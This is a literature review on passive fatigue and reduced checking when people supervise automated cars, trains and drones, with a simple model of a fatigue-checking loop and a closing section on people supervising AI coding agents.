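Chong and Baldwin point out that decades of research have not produced an accepted definition of the resources that depletion theorists say run low. This is a serious weakness, because if researchers infer depletion only from worse performance, they cannot use depletion to explain that performance.

Energy use probably does not explain this fatigue. Chong and Baldwin cite evidence that the brain uses energy at a nearly constant rate, whether a person is doing a task or resting. Doing a task changes local blood flow by 5% or less. Even when more blood reaches a region, the neurons there do not increase their oxygen use to the same extent.

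Saxby and colleagues cite a finding that a 36-minute monotonous simulated drive slowed blood flow to the brain, and they interpret the slowing as a loss of alertness. They may well be right, but slower blood flow does not show that the brain was short of fuel.

Chong and Baldwin suggest that sustained attention may instead produce a build-up of strengthened connections between neurons, which the brain has to rebalance during sleep. They use this to explain active fatigue, which they associate with prolonged mental work, and attribute passive fatigue to low arousal. On this view, depletion and underload need not be rival theories, because they describe different kinds of fatigue.

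This division differs from Desmond and Hancock's, which depends on how much the person has to move. Under Chong and Baldwin's definition, someone who sits still but searches hard for subtle hazards could develop active fatigue. Greenlee's drivers would therefore be actively fatigued by Chong and Baldwin's definition but passively fatigued by Desmond and Hancock's.

### Norepinephrine and loss of interest

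Chong and Baldwin explain the fall in arousal through the locus coeruleus, a small structure in the brainstem. It supplies almost all the norepinephrine in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. This chemical influences how strongly neurons respond to signals.

The locus coeruleus fires at a baseline rate, and also in short bursts when something relevant to the task happens. Chong and Baldwin describe the relationship between the baseline rate and concentration as an upside-down U. People concentrate best when the rate is moderate, and the bursts then stand out clearly. When the rate is too low or too high, people have more trouble telling relevant signals from irrelevant ones and are more easily distracted.

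On this account, two regions towards the front of the brain help set the baseline by weighing the benefits of continuing against the drawbacks. As a task goes on, attention takes more effort and the rewards become familiar or predictable. The locus coeruleus changes its firing, and the person's attention broadens as they look for something more worthwhile. They may start daydreaming.

If this is right, low arousal and effort withdrawal could be parts of one process. The brain would reduce its support for a task because the task no longer seemed worth the effort, and the person would feel this as a loss of interest. This would also explain why rewards help. In the vigilance experiment that Chong and Baldwin cite, people who received rewards performed better and had wider pupils, and researchers often use pupil size as an indirect sign of locus coeruleus activity.

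The idea that fatigue comes from weighing costs and benefits is still mostly a hypothesis when applied to automated driving. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, Chong and Baldwin support it with a study of people supervising a simulated car that controlled its own speed and steering. The participants' pupils steadily shrank, they reported more mind-wandering by the end, and their responses to tones tended to slow. But this pattern also fits ordinary low arousal, which involves no such weighing.

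Chong and Baldwin are also inconsistent about whether baseline firing rises or falls in passive fatigue. They treat the baseline rate as an indicator of arousal and small pupils as a sign of a low rate, which would mean that passively fatigued drivers have too little baseline activity. But they also write that baseline activity tends to be high when arousal is low, and that it increases as people lose interest in a task. The pupils of people supervising the car shrink, which fits too little activity, but the search for something more rewarding that Chong and Baldwin propose requires too much.

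## Does passive fatigue reduce checking, and does less checking deepen the fatigue?

If passive fatigue comes partly from withdrawing effort, people who have it should check the automation less. They would then have even less to do, which might tire them further. Matthews raises the possibility of a "vicious cycle" in his slides, though he puts a question mark after it.

The idea combines four claims:

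- Supervising automation lowers task engagement.
- People with low engagement check the automation less.
- Tired people hand more of their work to the automation.
- Checking less lowers engagement further.

Simulator experiments by Saxby and colleagues, and later experiments, support the claim that automation lowers engagement, but that is a one-way effect. For a loop to exist, lower engagement has to change what people do, and that change has to lower their engagement further. This could happen if people check the automation less, or if drivers switch it on more often and so have less to do.

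### Automation that always fails at the same rate

The classic evidence on checking comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation handled a set of meters. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be one of these experiments in more detail.

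In that experiment, 24 people each had four meters showing temperature and pressure. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, each moving a pointer away from its normal position. The automation caught most of them, turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told people to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

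For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of these people, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between catching 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but people with the alternating automation caught more of the malfunctions it missed in every later block. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

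Having too little to do cannot explain the difference between the groups, although passive fatigue might seem a natural explanation because the constant automation was more monotonous. Both groups had an average of 4.5 malfunctions to catch per block. Within the constant group, people who had to catch seven per block did no better than those who had to catch two.

The 1993 paper also has stronger evidence against fatigue as the explanation. People who had only the meters to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They had less to do than people who were also tracking a target and managing fuel, so if underload were the cause, they should have done worse. People failed to check when other tasks competed for their attention.

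This fits a theory that Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey published in 2010. As Wohleber et al. describe it, people rely too much on automation mainly when they have too many demands on their attention. Automation that lightens the workload should therefore make over-reliance less likely. Under the effort theory, over-reliance should instead become more likely during a long, easy task, because a tired person lowers their standards and lets the machine do more.

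Parasuraman and colleagues explained their 1992 results using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an opinion of a device when they first use it, and that the opinion hardens each time the device behaves the same way. In their account, people whose automation kept changing had less chance to settle on an opinion, so they kept checking.

Langer listed routine and repetition among the causes of this mindset. Both are also thought to cause passive fatigue, so they could make a person complacent and fatigued without either state causing the other. Alternating reliability may also have kept people more engaged. The researchers in the 1992 experiment did not measure fatigue or engagement, so their results cannot show whether either of these things happened.

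In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people monitored automation better when the allocation of tasks between person and machine changed during the work. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because the changes could have relieved fatigue or stopped people from taking the automation for granted.

People can also miss a failure despite checking, for example by looking at a meter without noticing that its pointer has moved. They check imperfectly from the start. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people supervised one automated task for ten minutes at a time while doing two others by hand, and noted any small faults in the automation. They reported 50% of the faults in tracking, 40% in the meters and 25% in fuel management. Ten minutes is not long to become fatigued, though some people may have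 forgotten faults before they could report them.

### One failure in half an hour

Few people would use a machine that needed correcting several times every ten minutes. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested how well people noticed a failure that happened only once. One group had a simple monitoring task, another had a more complex one, and a third had the complex one along with other work.

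Among people who had the simple task or several tasks, more noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than when it came in the last ten. People who had only the complex monitoring task noticed it equally well at either time.

These results come closer to supporting the loop, because detection got worse with time. Underload could explain the decline on the simple task, and a complex display may have prevented it by giving people enough to think about. But underload doesn't explain the decline well for people who had several tasks. They may have gradually shifted their attention to the work that needed constant input.

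The abstracts of the 1993 and 1996 papers mention no measure of fatigue, so neither study is direct evidence that tired people check less. They show that people catch fewer failures under certain conditions, some of which might also be tiring.

### Engagement and neglected images

The drone experiment by Wohleber et al. measured both engagement and performance. Students had to open each image from a queue, and it disappeared if they did not deal with it within 30 seconds, or 20 seconds for images of tanks. The researchers called an image neglected if the student never opened it.

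Neglect increased after the first 45 minutes. In the second hour, students who reported higher engagement neglected fewer of the symbol-counting images. Each additional standard deviation of engagement went with about a quarter of a standard deviation less neglect, other things being equal (standardised coefficient −.24). Engagement did not predict neglect of the tank images.

This is the most direct evidence here that disengaged people check less, but it is weak. The students rated their engagement only after the mission, so those who had ignored many images may have reported low engagement because they had done so little. Leaving an image unopened also means skipping a task, which is different from accepting a recommendation without checking it.

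The article also reports these results inconsistently. According to the text, distressed students neglected more images, but the negative coefficients for distress in the table would mean that they neglected fewer. Reversing the scale would resolve this but give the coefficient for engagement the wrong sign, so at least one of the two results must contain an error.

Accuracy is a better indicator of whether students examined the images they opened. It fell most among students who judged tanks with the less reliable automation. Their accuracy stayed at about its starting level for most of the first 45 minutes, then declined for an hour. By the seventh 15-minute period, it was almost two standard deviations below that level. It returned to the starting level in the eighth and last period.

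Wohleber et al. think the students tried harder because they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. If so, the students had stopped making the effort to check but could still do it when they had a reason to.

The article does not discuss the mismatch between this recovery and how engaged students said they felt. On the final questionnaire, which asked about the last ten minutes, they reported engagement still far below its level before training. Yet in the last 15 minutes, students in both groups were at least as accurate on both kinds of image as they had been at the start. Practice may have improved their accuracy, and some students may have described how they felt over the whole mission. But taken at face value, the results suggest that people can feel thoroughly disengaged and still check well, at least for a few minutes.

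### Do tired people hand over more?

In 2012, Neubauer and colleagues gave drivers a choice in *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*. During a 35-minute drive, they could switch on full automation for five minutes at a time. Matthews reports that 44 drivers used it and 49 did not. Drivers who were already tired before the drive were more likely to use it. (One of his slides appears to say the reverse, that more engaged drivers used it more, perhaps because the word "low" is missing.)

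Having the option did not relieve the drivers' fatigue. *Simulator Methodologies for Investigating Fatigue and Stress in the Automated Vehicle* (Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues, 2010), a review of three simulator studies, reaches the same conclusion.

Tired drivers do seem to hand more of the driving over to automation. But these drivers were already tired when they started, perhaps because they had slept badly or had a long day. In a loop, supervising automation would fatigue drivers, who would then choose to use it more. Testing for this would mean tracking how engaged drivers were each time they switched the automation on.

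Distress increased more in the drivers who used the automation than in those who did not, which is why Matthews asks about a vicious cycle. This comparison cannot show that the automation caused the extra distress, because the drivers chose whether to use it. Distress is also not the usual sign of passive fatigue.

It is fairer to compare all drivers who had the option of using automation with all those who didn't have it, but this may understate the effect of using automation. About half of the drivers with the option never used it, so the group average would show only about half of any harm to those who did.

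As the drone students became fatigued, they accepted fewer of the automation's recommendations for the images of tanks. Wohleber et al. had expected them to accept more, which would have fit the loop. At first the students agreed with the automation more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end they agreed less often than it justified. Agreement on the symbol-counting images showed no clear trend, and engagement did not predict agreement on either task.

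Agreement may have fallen because the students were learning that the automation was poor. Half of them had a system that was less than about 70% reliable, and Wohleber et al. cite a review of 20 studies which found that automation below that level is worse than none. But the students had already practised with the same automation, and agreement also fell among those with the more reliable version, though by less.

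Wohleber et al. suggest that judging a recommendation is an extra task, which tired people drop by ignoring the recommendation and deciding for themselves. If so, fatigue can reduce checking and reliance at the same time. The agreement score is not enough to confirm this, because a student who studies an image and agrees gets the same score as one who clicks "confirm" without looking.

The difference between the drivers and the drone students may come from what happens when a person ignores the automation. A drone student who ignored a recommendation still had to make the decision, whereas a self-steering car keeps steering when its driver ignores it. Fatigue could therefore make people rely more on automation that acts unless they intervene, and less on automation that only gives advice.

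### Does checking less make people less engaged?

The claim that less checking deepens fatigue has the least evidence. In the most relevant experiment, run on a test track by Figalová and colleagues, participants were sleepier than in manual driving only if they did not have to supervise the car constantly. But the rides were short, and being sleepy is not the same as being disengaged.

Checking may keep people alert only when they can act on what they find. Wohleber et al. cite a drone simulation in which people became worse at detecting warnings over about half an hour. In a follow-up, anyone who spotted a threat could destroy it with the mouse, and the decline disappeared. People who check a very reliable machine almost never find anything to act on, so checking less might make little difference to their engagement.

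Checking itself can also be tiring, as it seems to have been for Greenlee and colleagues' drivers. If that is typical, people who check less get a rest, and their engagement might fall more slowly. Checking less would then limit the fatigue instead of deepening it, though it would still be dangerous.

The drone experiment gives little help in deciding between these possibilities, since having more mistakes to find made no reported difference to engagement.

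### A loop in numbers

Suppose a loop does exist. A simple model with invented numbers shows what it would do. Let D be a person's disengagement, which starts at 0. In every ten-minute block, D rises by 0.10 because the job is dull, and by a further gD because disengaged people check less. It also falls by 0.5D, because people partly recover, for instance by noticing that their attention has drifted. So after each block:

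new D = D + 0.10 + gD − 0.5D

The strength of the loop, g, is the product of two effects. If each unit of disengagement reduces checking by 0.6 units, and each lost unit of checking adds 0.5 units of disengagement, then g is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If either effect is zero, g is zero and there is no loop.

With g = 0.3, D is 0.10 after the first block. In the second block it rises by 0.13 and falls by 0.05, which brings it to 0.18. It then increases by less each block and approaches 0.50, where the rise and fall would both be 0.25.

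| Time supervising | No loop (g = 0) | Moderate loop (g = 0.3) | Strong loop (g = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30 minutes | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 1 hour | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 2 hours | 0.20 | 0.47 | 2.14 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 0.50 | Keeps growing |

A vicious cycle can make fatigue worse without making it grow indefinitely. The moderate loop makes people two and a half times as disengaged as they would be without it, but their disengagement still levels off. When g is below 0.5, D settles at 0.10 / (0.5 − g). Above 0.5, disengagement adds to itself faster than people recover, so D keeps growing.

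If checking is tiring, g is negative. With g = −0.3, D settles at 0.125, which is lower than with no loop at all.

### What it means if fatigue levels off

Fatigue may level off during a drive, as alpha power did in *Mind the road*. If it does, the strong loop is unlikely, but the moderate one remains possible.

A plateau cannot show that a loop exists either, because D would settle at 0.50 without one if the job were duller and added 0.25 per block instead of 0.10. The loop does slow D's approach to its final level. D gets halfway there in ten minutes with g = 0 and in about half an hour with g = 0.3. But a person who recovers slowly for some other reason would show the same delay.

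Even a strong loop would eventually produce a plateau, because someone who has stopped checking altogether cannot check any less. But in *Mind the road*, average engagement was still well above the bottom of the scale after an hour of automation, so a strong loop that had already reached its limit is unlikely to explain the plateau.

Short experiments do little to answer this question, because the table's three columns are identical after ten minutes and still fairly close after 30. In the first experiment by Saxby and colleagues, engagement was significantly lower after 50 minutes than after 10, but engagement after 30 minutes did not differ significantly from either. Those results are consistent with a decline that slows down, speeds up or continues at a constant rate.

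### An experiment that could test the loop

No published study appears to have measured all the links between fatigue and checking in the same people over time. Parasuraman and colleagues tracked detection but did not measure fatigue. Neubauer and colleagues recorded who chose automation, and Wohleber et al. tracked performance for two hours, but both relied on questionnaires before and after the task to measure fatigue.

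A better study would have people supervise a reliable system for at least two hours and answer two or three questions about their engagement every ten minutes. The system would hide its readings until the person pressed a button, so the researchers could count every check. People could also choose how much of the work to automate. A few real failures would show whether the checks were effective. Researchers would also need to ask about trust and sleepiness, since either could change how often people check.

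If researchers measured engagement and checking in each block of a task, they could see whether people who were less engaged than usual in one block checked less in the next, and whether checking less was followed by lower engagement. But both could decline simply because time was passing. To find out whether one causes the other, researchers would have to change each separately.

To change engagement, researchers could offer randomly chosen people a bonus halfway through, regardless of how often they checked. If those people became more engaged and then checked more, low engagement had probably been reducing their checking. The bonus might also make people feel obliged to work harder, so a short rest would be a useful alternative.

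To vary how much people check, the researchers could let one group check whenever they liked and require another to check at a fixed rate, matching the first group's rate in its opening ten minutes. Both groups would start out checking equally often, but only the first could check less over time. If fatigue and reduced checking reinforce each other, the first group should gradually become less engaged than the second. If the first group checks less but both stay equally engaged, fatigue may reduce checking, but checking less does not deepen the fatigue. If the second group becomes less engaged than the first, checking is itself tiring.

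Asking people about their engagement every ten minutes might keep them alert, so the researchers should question some people only at the end and compare how often the two groups checked.

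## Does it occur on real roads, on railways and in drone control?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators, where drivers who stop watching are in no physical danger. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, suggest that real danger may keep people engaged in ways simulators don't capture. They add that simulator experiments often prevent people from using their normal ways of staying alert. Commuters can turn on the radio or shift in their seats, but the students in the Cincinnati experiment had to hand over even their watches. Both differences would make simulators exaggerate passive fatigue.

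Other differences could make simulators understate passive fatigue. People in experiments are usually new to the automation, whereas a car's owner may have supervised it for hundreds of hours without a serious failure. Real automation also requires less intervention. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of an automated car on public roads whose driver had to do something only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 mph, that interval is two and a half to four hours, longer than any simulated drive described so far.

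Only two of the 20 articles in McWilliams and Ward's review used real roads. One had ten drivers, who drove for about 13 minutes. The other had 22 drivers and lasted an hour. It appears to be the motorway study in which drivers responded more slowly to vibrations when using automation and as time went on. That result fits passive fatigue, but larger experiments since then have mostly not shown it.

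### Short drives in Utah

In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) tested 71 drivers aged 21 to 64 on two motorways near Salt Lake City. None had used partial automation before. They drove four different cars, each able to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. The researchers told them to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road. Each measured drive lasted 18 minutes, and drivers covered the same roads with and without automation.

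Neither heart rate nor heart-rate variability differed significantly between driving with and without automation. The drivers also had to press a button whenever a device on their arm vibrated, which happened every three to five seconds. Averaged across the cars and age groups, they responded about 14 milliseconds more slowly with automation, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .10). Afterwards, they tended to disagree that automation had made the journey boring or allowed them to daydream.

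Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, so Lohani and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models predict the data. On all three measures, the data were at least 2,500 times more likely under a model that ignored automation than under one that included it. By convention, this is extreme evidence of no effect. However, the model that included automation also let its effect vary with the driver's age and the car, and Bayes factors penalise this flexibility. The result is therefore probably better evidence against a complicated set of effects than against a small, general slowing.

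McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023), in *This is your brain on autopilot*, recorded brain waves from what appear to be the same 71 drivers. According to Strayer and colleagues, automation made no difference to the signals they use to measure workload and visual engagement. The study adds a different kind of measurement but no new drivers, so it should not count as an independent replication.

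Poor equipment probably doesn't explain the null results. In *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024) checked whether each measure gave similar results when the same person drove on different days. With automation, reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.96 for alpha waves, 0.80 for heart rate and 0.69 for response time. But a measure can rank people consistently without being sensitive to changes within each person. Some people have stronger alpha waves than others, and would still have them on a day when they were bored.

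The experiment's design is a bigger concern. Eighteen minutes is short, everyone was trying out a new car, a researcher sat in the passenger seat, and the frequent vibrations may have prevented underload. The experiment is good evidence that partial automation doesn't make novices drowsy within about 15 minutes, but much weaker evidence about people who use it every day.

At least one of the Utah experiments found an effect. Biondi (2018) recorded heart rate while people drove a Tesla on real roads with its Autopilot system on, and Lohani and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that automation reduces demand. It may be the hour-long study in McWilliams and Ward's review, in which case the longer drive could explain the effect.

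### Six weeks of commuting

Strayer and colleagues tested whether drivers become less engaged once the novelty wears off. They recruited 30 people who had never used partial automation and measured them on the same two motorways. They then lent them the cars for six to eight weeks of commuting, and measured them again. (McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *This Is Your Brain on Autopilot 2.0*, report what appears to be the same experiment.)

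The brain recordings again showed no effect of automation, before or after the weeks of practice. Alpha waves were about four times as strong when people rested with their eyes closed in the parked car as when they drove, so the equipment could detect a large change. A driver who has lost interest but is still looking at the road would produce a much smaller change.

The vibration task did show a difference this time. Before the weeks of commuting, drivers on I-15, a straight and busy motorway, took 476 milliseconds to respond with automation and 431 without it. Afterwards, that gap had shrunk from 45 milliseconds to 20. On I-80, which winds through mountains, the gap went from 48 milliseconds to 45. Drivers also missed slightly more of the vibrations with automation.

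Strayer and colleagues interpret slower responses as a sign that drivers were giving more of their attention to the road. If they are right, supervising the car was harder work than driving it, and practice made people pay less attention on the easier motorway. Lohani and colleagues point out that drowsiness and fatigue also slow responses on this task. But fatigue does not easily explain why the gap in response times was already there when the cars were new to people, or why it narrowed as they got used to them. The pattern looks more like the effort of using an unfamiliar system than like underload.

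It is less clear why 30 drivers showed an effect that 71 did not. Different statistical methods may be part of the reason. Lohani and colleagues averaged each person's response times before comparing them, while Strayer and colleagues seem to have analysed nearly 60,000 individual responses. Analysing individual responses makes a small difference much easier to detect, but it can also make the result look more certain than it is if automation slows some drivers and not others.

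The commutes are more informative, because nobody sat beside the driver and there were no vibrations to respond to. Cameras filmed the drivers and the road. The researchers told participants to use the automation as often as they felt comfortable, except on one randomly chosen day a week, when they had to drive manually. Trained observers watched 297 hours of video from the motorway parts of these journeys, with the automation display covered, and noted when drivers yawned, nodded or had heavy eyelids.

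On days when drivers could choose whether to use automation, they showed more signs of fatigue while using it than while driving manually (p = .02). This may partly reflect road conditions rather than passive fatigue, because drivers used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, so the manual stretches were probably livelier. Compared with the weekly manual day, when drivers had no choice, fatigue was only slightly higher with automation. That difference was not significant (p = .35) and did not grow over the weeks.

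Strayer and colleagues write in their summary that automation "did not affect fidgeting or fatigue", but these results don't support so strong a claim. A study of 30 people could miss a modest effect, and the observers were looking for signs of sleepiness, not loss of interest. The commutes were also fairly short; participants could qualify with only 20 minutes on the motorway each way.

Drivers did fidget more and use their phones more as the weeks went on, but they also did so on the manual days, so they may simply have relaxed as they got to know the car, or forgotten about the camera. The automation also gave more frequent warnings. Most of the cars gave one when they didn't detect the driver's hands on the wheel, and the Cadillac gave one when the driver looked away from the road. Drivers may have been paying less attention, or they may have learned to wait for the reminder.

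In surveys, participants said they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander as they got used to the system. This is the closest evidence in the Utah research to a loss of task engagement. First-time users in the 2021 experiment, by contrast, mostly denied daydreaming. But being comfortable with mind-wandering is an attitude, and it could come from growing trust in the car as easily as from fatigue.

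### Day and night on a Swedish motorway

The Utah researchers excluded anyone who had slept less than six hours before a test drive, but Ahlström and colleagues (2021) deliberately included tired drivers. Their paper *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* compared manual driving with partial automation in 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway, in the daytime after a full night's sleep and at night when they were short of sleep.

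Automation led to slightly higher sleepiness ratings, longer blinks, a slower heart rate and stronger alpha and theta waves. But most of the sleepiness came from driving at night. When drivers were rested and it was light, automation had little or no harmful effect on their alertness.

This agrees with the Utah results for rested drivers, and suggests that supervising a car is dangerous mainly because it lets an existing need for sleep take over. If monitoring produced a distinct state of fatigue, rested drivers should have shown it too. The simulator results of Meteier and colleagues suggest otherwise, but their study compared two kinds of road, not automation with manual driving.

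Ahlström and colleagues mostly measured sleepiness, and the Utah observers mostly looked for signs of it on video. So the road studies give fairly consistent evidence that automation does little to make rested people sleepy in the daytime, but they hardly address whether it makes people lose interest.

### Train drivers

Railways classify automation by grade. In grade 1, the driver controls the train. In grade 2, the train accelerates and brakes by itself, while a driver in the cab looks after the doors, supervises the system and deals with anything unexpected. Grade 3 trains run without a driver in the cab but with staff on board, and grade 4 trains need no staff on board. The grade 2 driver's job is the closest to supervising an automated car.

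Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp studied this job in *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation* (2019). According to Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), the 2019 study found lower workload but more fatigue at grade 2 than at grade 3. Desmond and Hancock's theory predicts this combination of low workload and high fatigue for monitoring. The result also suggests that fatigue does not simply increase with the amount of automation. The worst arrangement may be a middle level, where a person has to keep watching but has lost most of the work. However, a comparison between two grades of automation cannot show that supervising a train is more tiring than driving one.

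Bosch and colleagues' own study, published in August 2026, tested fourteen professional train drivers in a simulated cab and six others on a real line in Saxony. Each person drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a memory task and then drove for another 15 minutes. The task was an N-back like the one Coyne and colleagues used, but with spoken numbers. The drivers on the real line did it while the train stood still.

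Average sleepiness on the nine-point Karolinska scale rose from 3.21 to 5.50 in the simulator and from 2.17 to 3.33 on the real line. Heart-rate variability increased and breathing slowed in both places, as expected when people become less alert. None of these changes was statistically significant. Brain waves, blinks and skin conductance showed no clear sign of fatigue. On the second drive, drivers sounded the horn sooner after seeing an orange target beside the track, probably because they had practised.

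Bosch and colleagues were interested in passive fatigue, but their study could hardly have produced it, because it used an hour of demanding memory work, which they acknowledge is a way to cause active fatigue. No group drove without the memory task, so even a significant change could have come from two hours of sitting with sensors attached. Only the simulated train controlled its own speed. The drivers on the real line drove manually, on track that the railway had closed to other trains.

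With six people, any of several differences between the two groups could explain the lower sleepiness on the real line. Bosch and colleagues raise the possibility that being on a real line keeps people alert. But the drivers there were also 14 years older on average, were tested in March instead of July and August, and had to control the speed.

The study does show how hard it is to measure fatigue in a working cab. Vibration broke the sensors' connections and too many wireless devices interfered with each other, so only three of the six drivers on the real line produced usable response times.

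An older Korean study by Song and colleagues, described by Bosch and colleagues, recorded locomotive drivers at work. The drivers' heart rate and beta waves rose around station stops and tunnels. Someone who brakes for every station therefore gets regular moments of tension, even on a familiar line. Grade 2 automation takes over the braking. To find out whether those moments disappear too, researchers could compare the same drivers on the same line before and after the change, but nobody seems to have done so.

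### Four hours with drones

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, much longer than any of the driving experiments lasted. Software planned what the vehicles did, and the operator had to contribute only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group.

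On average, operators were distracted for almost half of the session, and they found it harder to keep their attention on the task as the hours passed. The best performer was attentive for most of the time, as a supervisor is supposed to be. The runner-up scored only 1% lower but was distracted for almost a third of the session. This person kept switching between the task and other things, and returned to the task often enough to help the software when needed.

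One operator is weak evidence, but the example suggests that the timing of the watching may matter more than the total time spent on it. The strategy also depends on the task, because a drone can often wait a minute for a new instruction, while a driver who looks up a minute late may already have crashed.

Distraction is also different from passive fatigue. Operators with nothing to do for half an hour may turn to something else out of boredom, and that might even keep them fresh. Their attention did get worse over time, which is consistent with fatigue, but it would also get worse if they had learned how rarely the system needed them.

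Wohleber et al. found that engagement fell steeply during a two-hour drone mission, but the mission kept participants fairly busy. Both experiments were simulations. In real operations, crews may work through the night, so a field study would have to separate the effects of the job from those of lost sleep.

### How the settings differ

The settings differ so much that we have little reason to expect the same result in all of them. The table compares how often people had to act, how long they watched and what else they could do.

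| Setting | How often the person has to act | Length of the watch | Other activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxby and colleagues' automated car (simulator) | Never while the automation is on | 10 to 50 minutes | None |
| Lohani and colleagues' test drives (real road) | Every 3 to 5 seconds, to answer a vibration | 18 minutes | Few, with a researcher in the car |
| Strayer and colleagues' commutes (real road) | When the car checks for hands or eyes, or conditions get difficult | At least 20 minutes each way | Radio, phone calls and some texting |
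| Grade 2 train | At stations and in unexpected events | Up to a working shift | Depends on the railway's rules |
| Cummings and colleagues' drones (simulator) | Every 10, 20 or 30 minutes | Four hours | Distracted for almost half of the time |

In the Utah test drives, which provide the firmest null results, people supervised for a short time while constantly performing small actions. The simulators that produced clear effects gave people far less to do, usually for longer. These differences may explain the conflicting results just as well as the difference between real and simulated roads. In *Mind the road*, for example, alpha waves were stronger with automation during hour-long drives in the dark. To find out whether being on a real road protects people, researchers would have to run the same drive, with the same tasks and duration, in a simulator and on a motorway. The test-track rides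 by Figalová and colleagues used a real car, but they were about as short as the Utah test drives.

People can act often without being engaged. Many trains have a pedal or handle that the driver must operate regularly to show they are awake. Bosch and colleagues review evidence that drivers learn to do this automatically and can keep doing it when they are no longer alert. The steering wheel checks in the Utah cars may have the same weakness, because a person can nudge a wheel without thinking about the road.

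### Which simulator findings carry over?

Road studies have not shown that automation soon makes rested drivers less alert on short daytime drives. The Utah and Swedish studies mostly agree on this, despite using different measures. For drivers already short of sleep, the Swedish study supports the simulator results, although driving at night reduced alertness more than automation did. The effect on long daytime drives is still unclear, because the hour-long motorway study had only 22 drivers and none of the larger studies kept rested people on the road for several hours.

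The evidence that supervision feels easy is mixed. The commuters in Strayer and colleagues' study said that automation made driving less stressful, but the researchers interpreted the commuters' response times as a sign that supervising was at first more demanding than driving. The drivers in Lohani and colleagues' experiment reported no significant reduction in stress.

Researchers have barely tested for loss of task engagement on real roads, although the idea of passive fatigue mainly depends on it. The hour-long study included an engagement questionnaire. The larger Utah studies relied on brain waves, heart rate, response times, video and surveys about attitudes to the car. A driver could lose most of their interest in the road without any of these changing much. Adding the Dundee questionnaire to a design like Strayer and colleagues', which randomly assigned manual days, would take little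 extra work and would provide the missing test.

The most important result for safety, slower braking after automation, has been found only in simulators. Researchers could not ethically send a van out in front of a commuter who has just taken back control. The nearest equivalent on real roads is a slower response to a vibration, but that delay was a few hundredths of a second, occurred while the automation was still on, and shrank with practice on one of the two motorways. A test-track study with a soft dummy vehicle would be a better substitute if the drivers first supervised the car for an hour or more.

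## Do people who supervise AI agents become fatigued in the same way?

Suppose a programmer gives an AI agent a task in the morning, and it works for 40 minutes before asking a question. If the agent is usually right, the programmer has little to do but watch. In the afternoon, the programmer runs many agents at once, and they keep asking for permission to run commands or returning code for review.

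The morning resembles supervising an automated car, so it fits the definition of passive fatigue, and engagement should fall while workload and distress stay low. The afternoon brings one demanding decision after another, which should cause active fatigue, with high workload, rising distress and a smaller loss of engagement. Because someone reading code hardly moves, the afternoon's fatigue fits Chong and Baldwin's mental version of active fatigue better than Desmond and Hancock's definition.

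Supervising reliable agents can still keep a person busy if they run many at once. If each agent needs a two-minute decision every 40 minutes, one agent takes up 5% of a person's time, ten take up 50%, and 20 take up all of it. Better agents could therefore lead to either kind of fatigue, depending on how many agents each person runs.

Someone with a single agent can also stop watching it, which a driver can't safely do. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* would give an agent a prompt, do something else and come back to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Neither was monitoring the agent, so the definition gives no reason to expect passive fatigue in them.

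*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) covers waits that are too brief for this. Sixteen people rated the mental demand of waiting for one agent at a median of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which supports the prediction that such waiting is undemanding. With a tool the researchers built for these waits, people said they considered more alternatives and made more progress of their own, and mental demand rose to 5.0. But none of the 11 survey questions covered fatigue, and short waits are unlikely to cause much of it.

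### "Brain fry"

Most of the direct evidence on fatigue concerns people with too much to check. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) describes how Julie Bedard and her colleagues, most of them at the consultancy, surveyed 1,488 US workers. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity".

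The survey measured fatigue only by asking people about it, and the question assumed that overload was the cause. A worker who was tired from watching an agent that never needed help would have had to answer no. The question also combined using AI with overseeing it.

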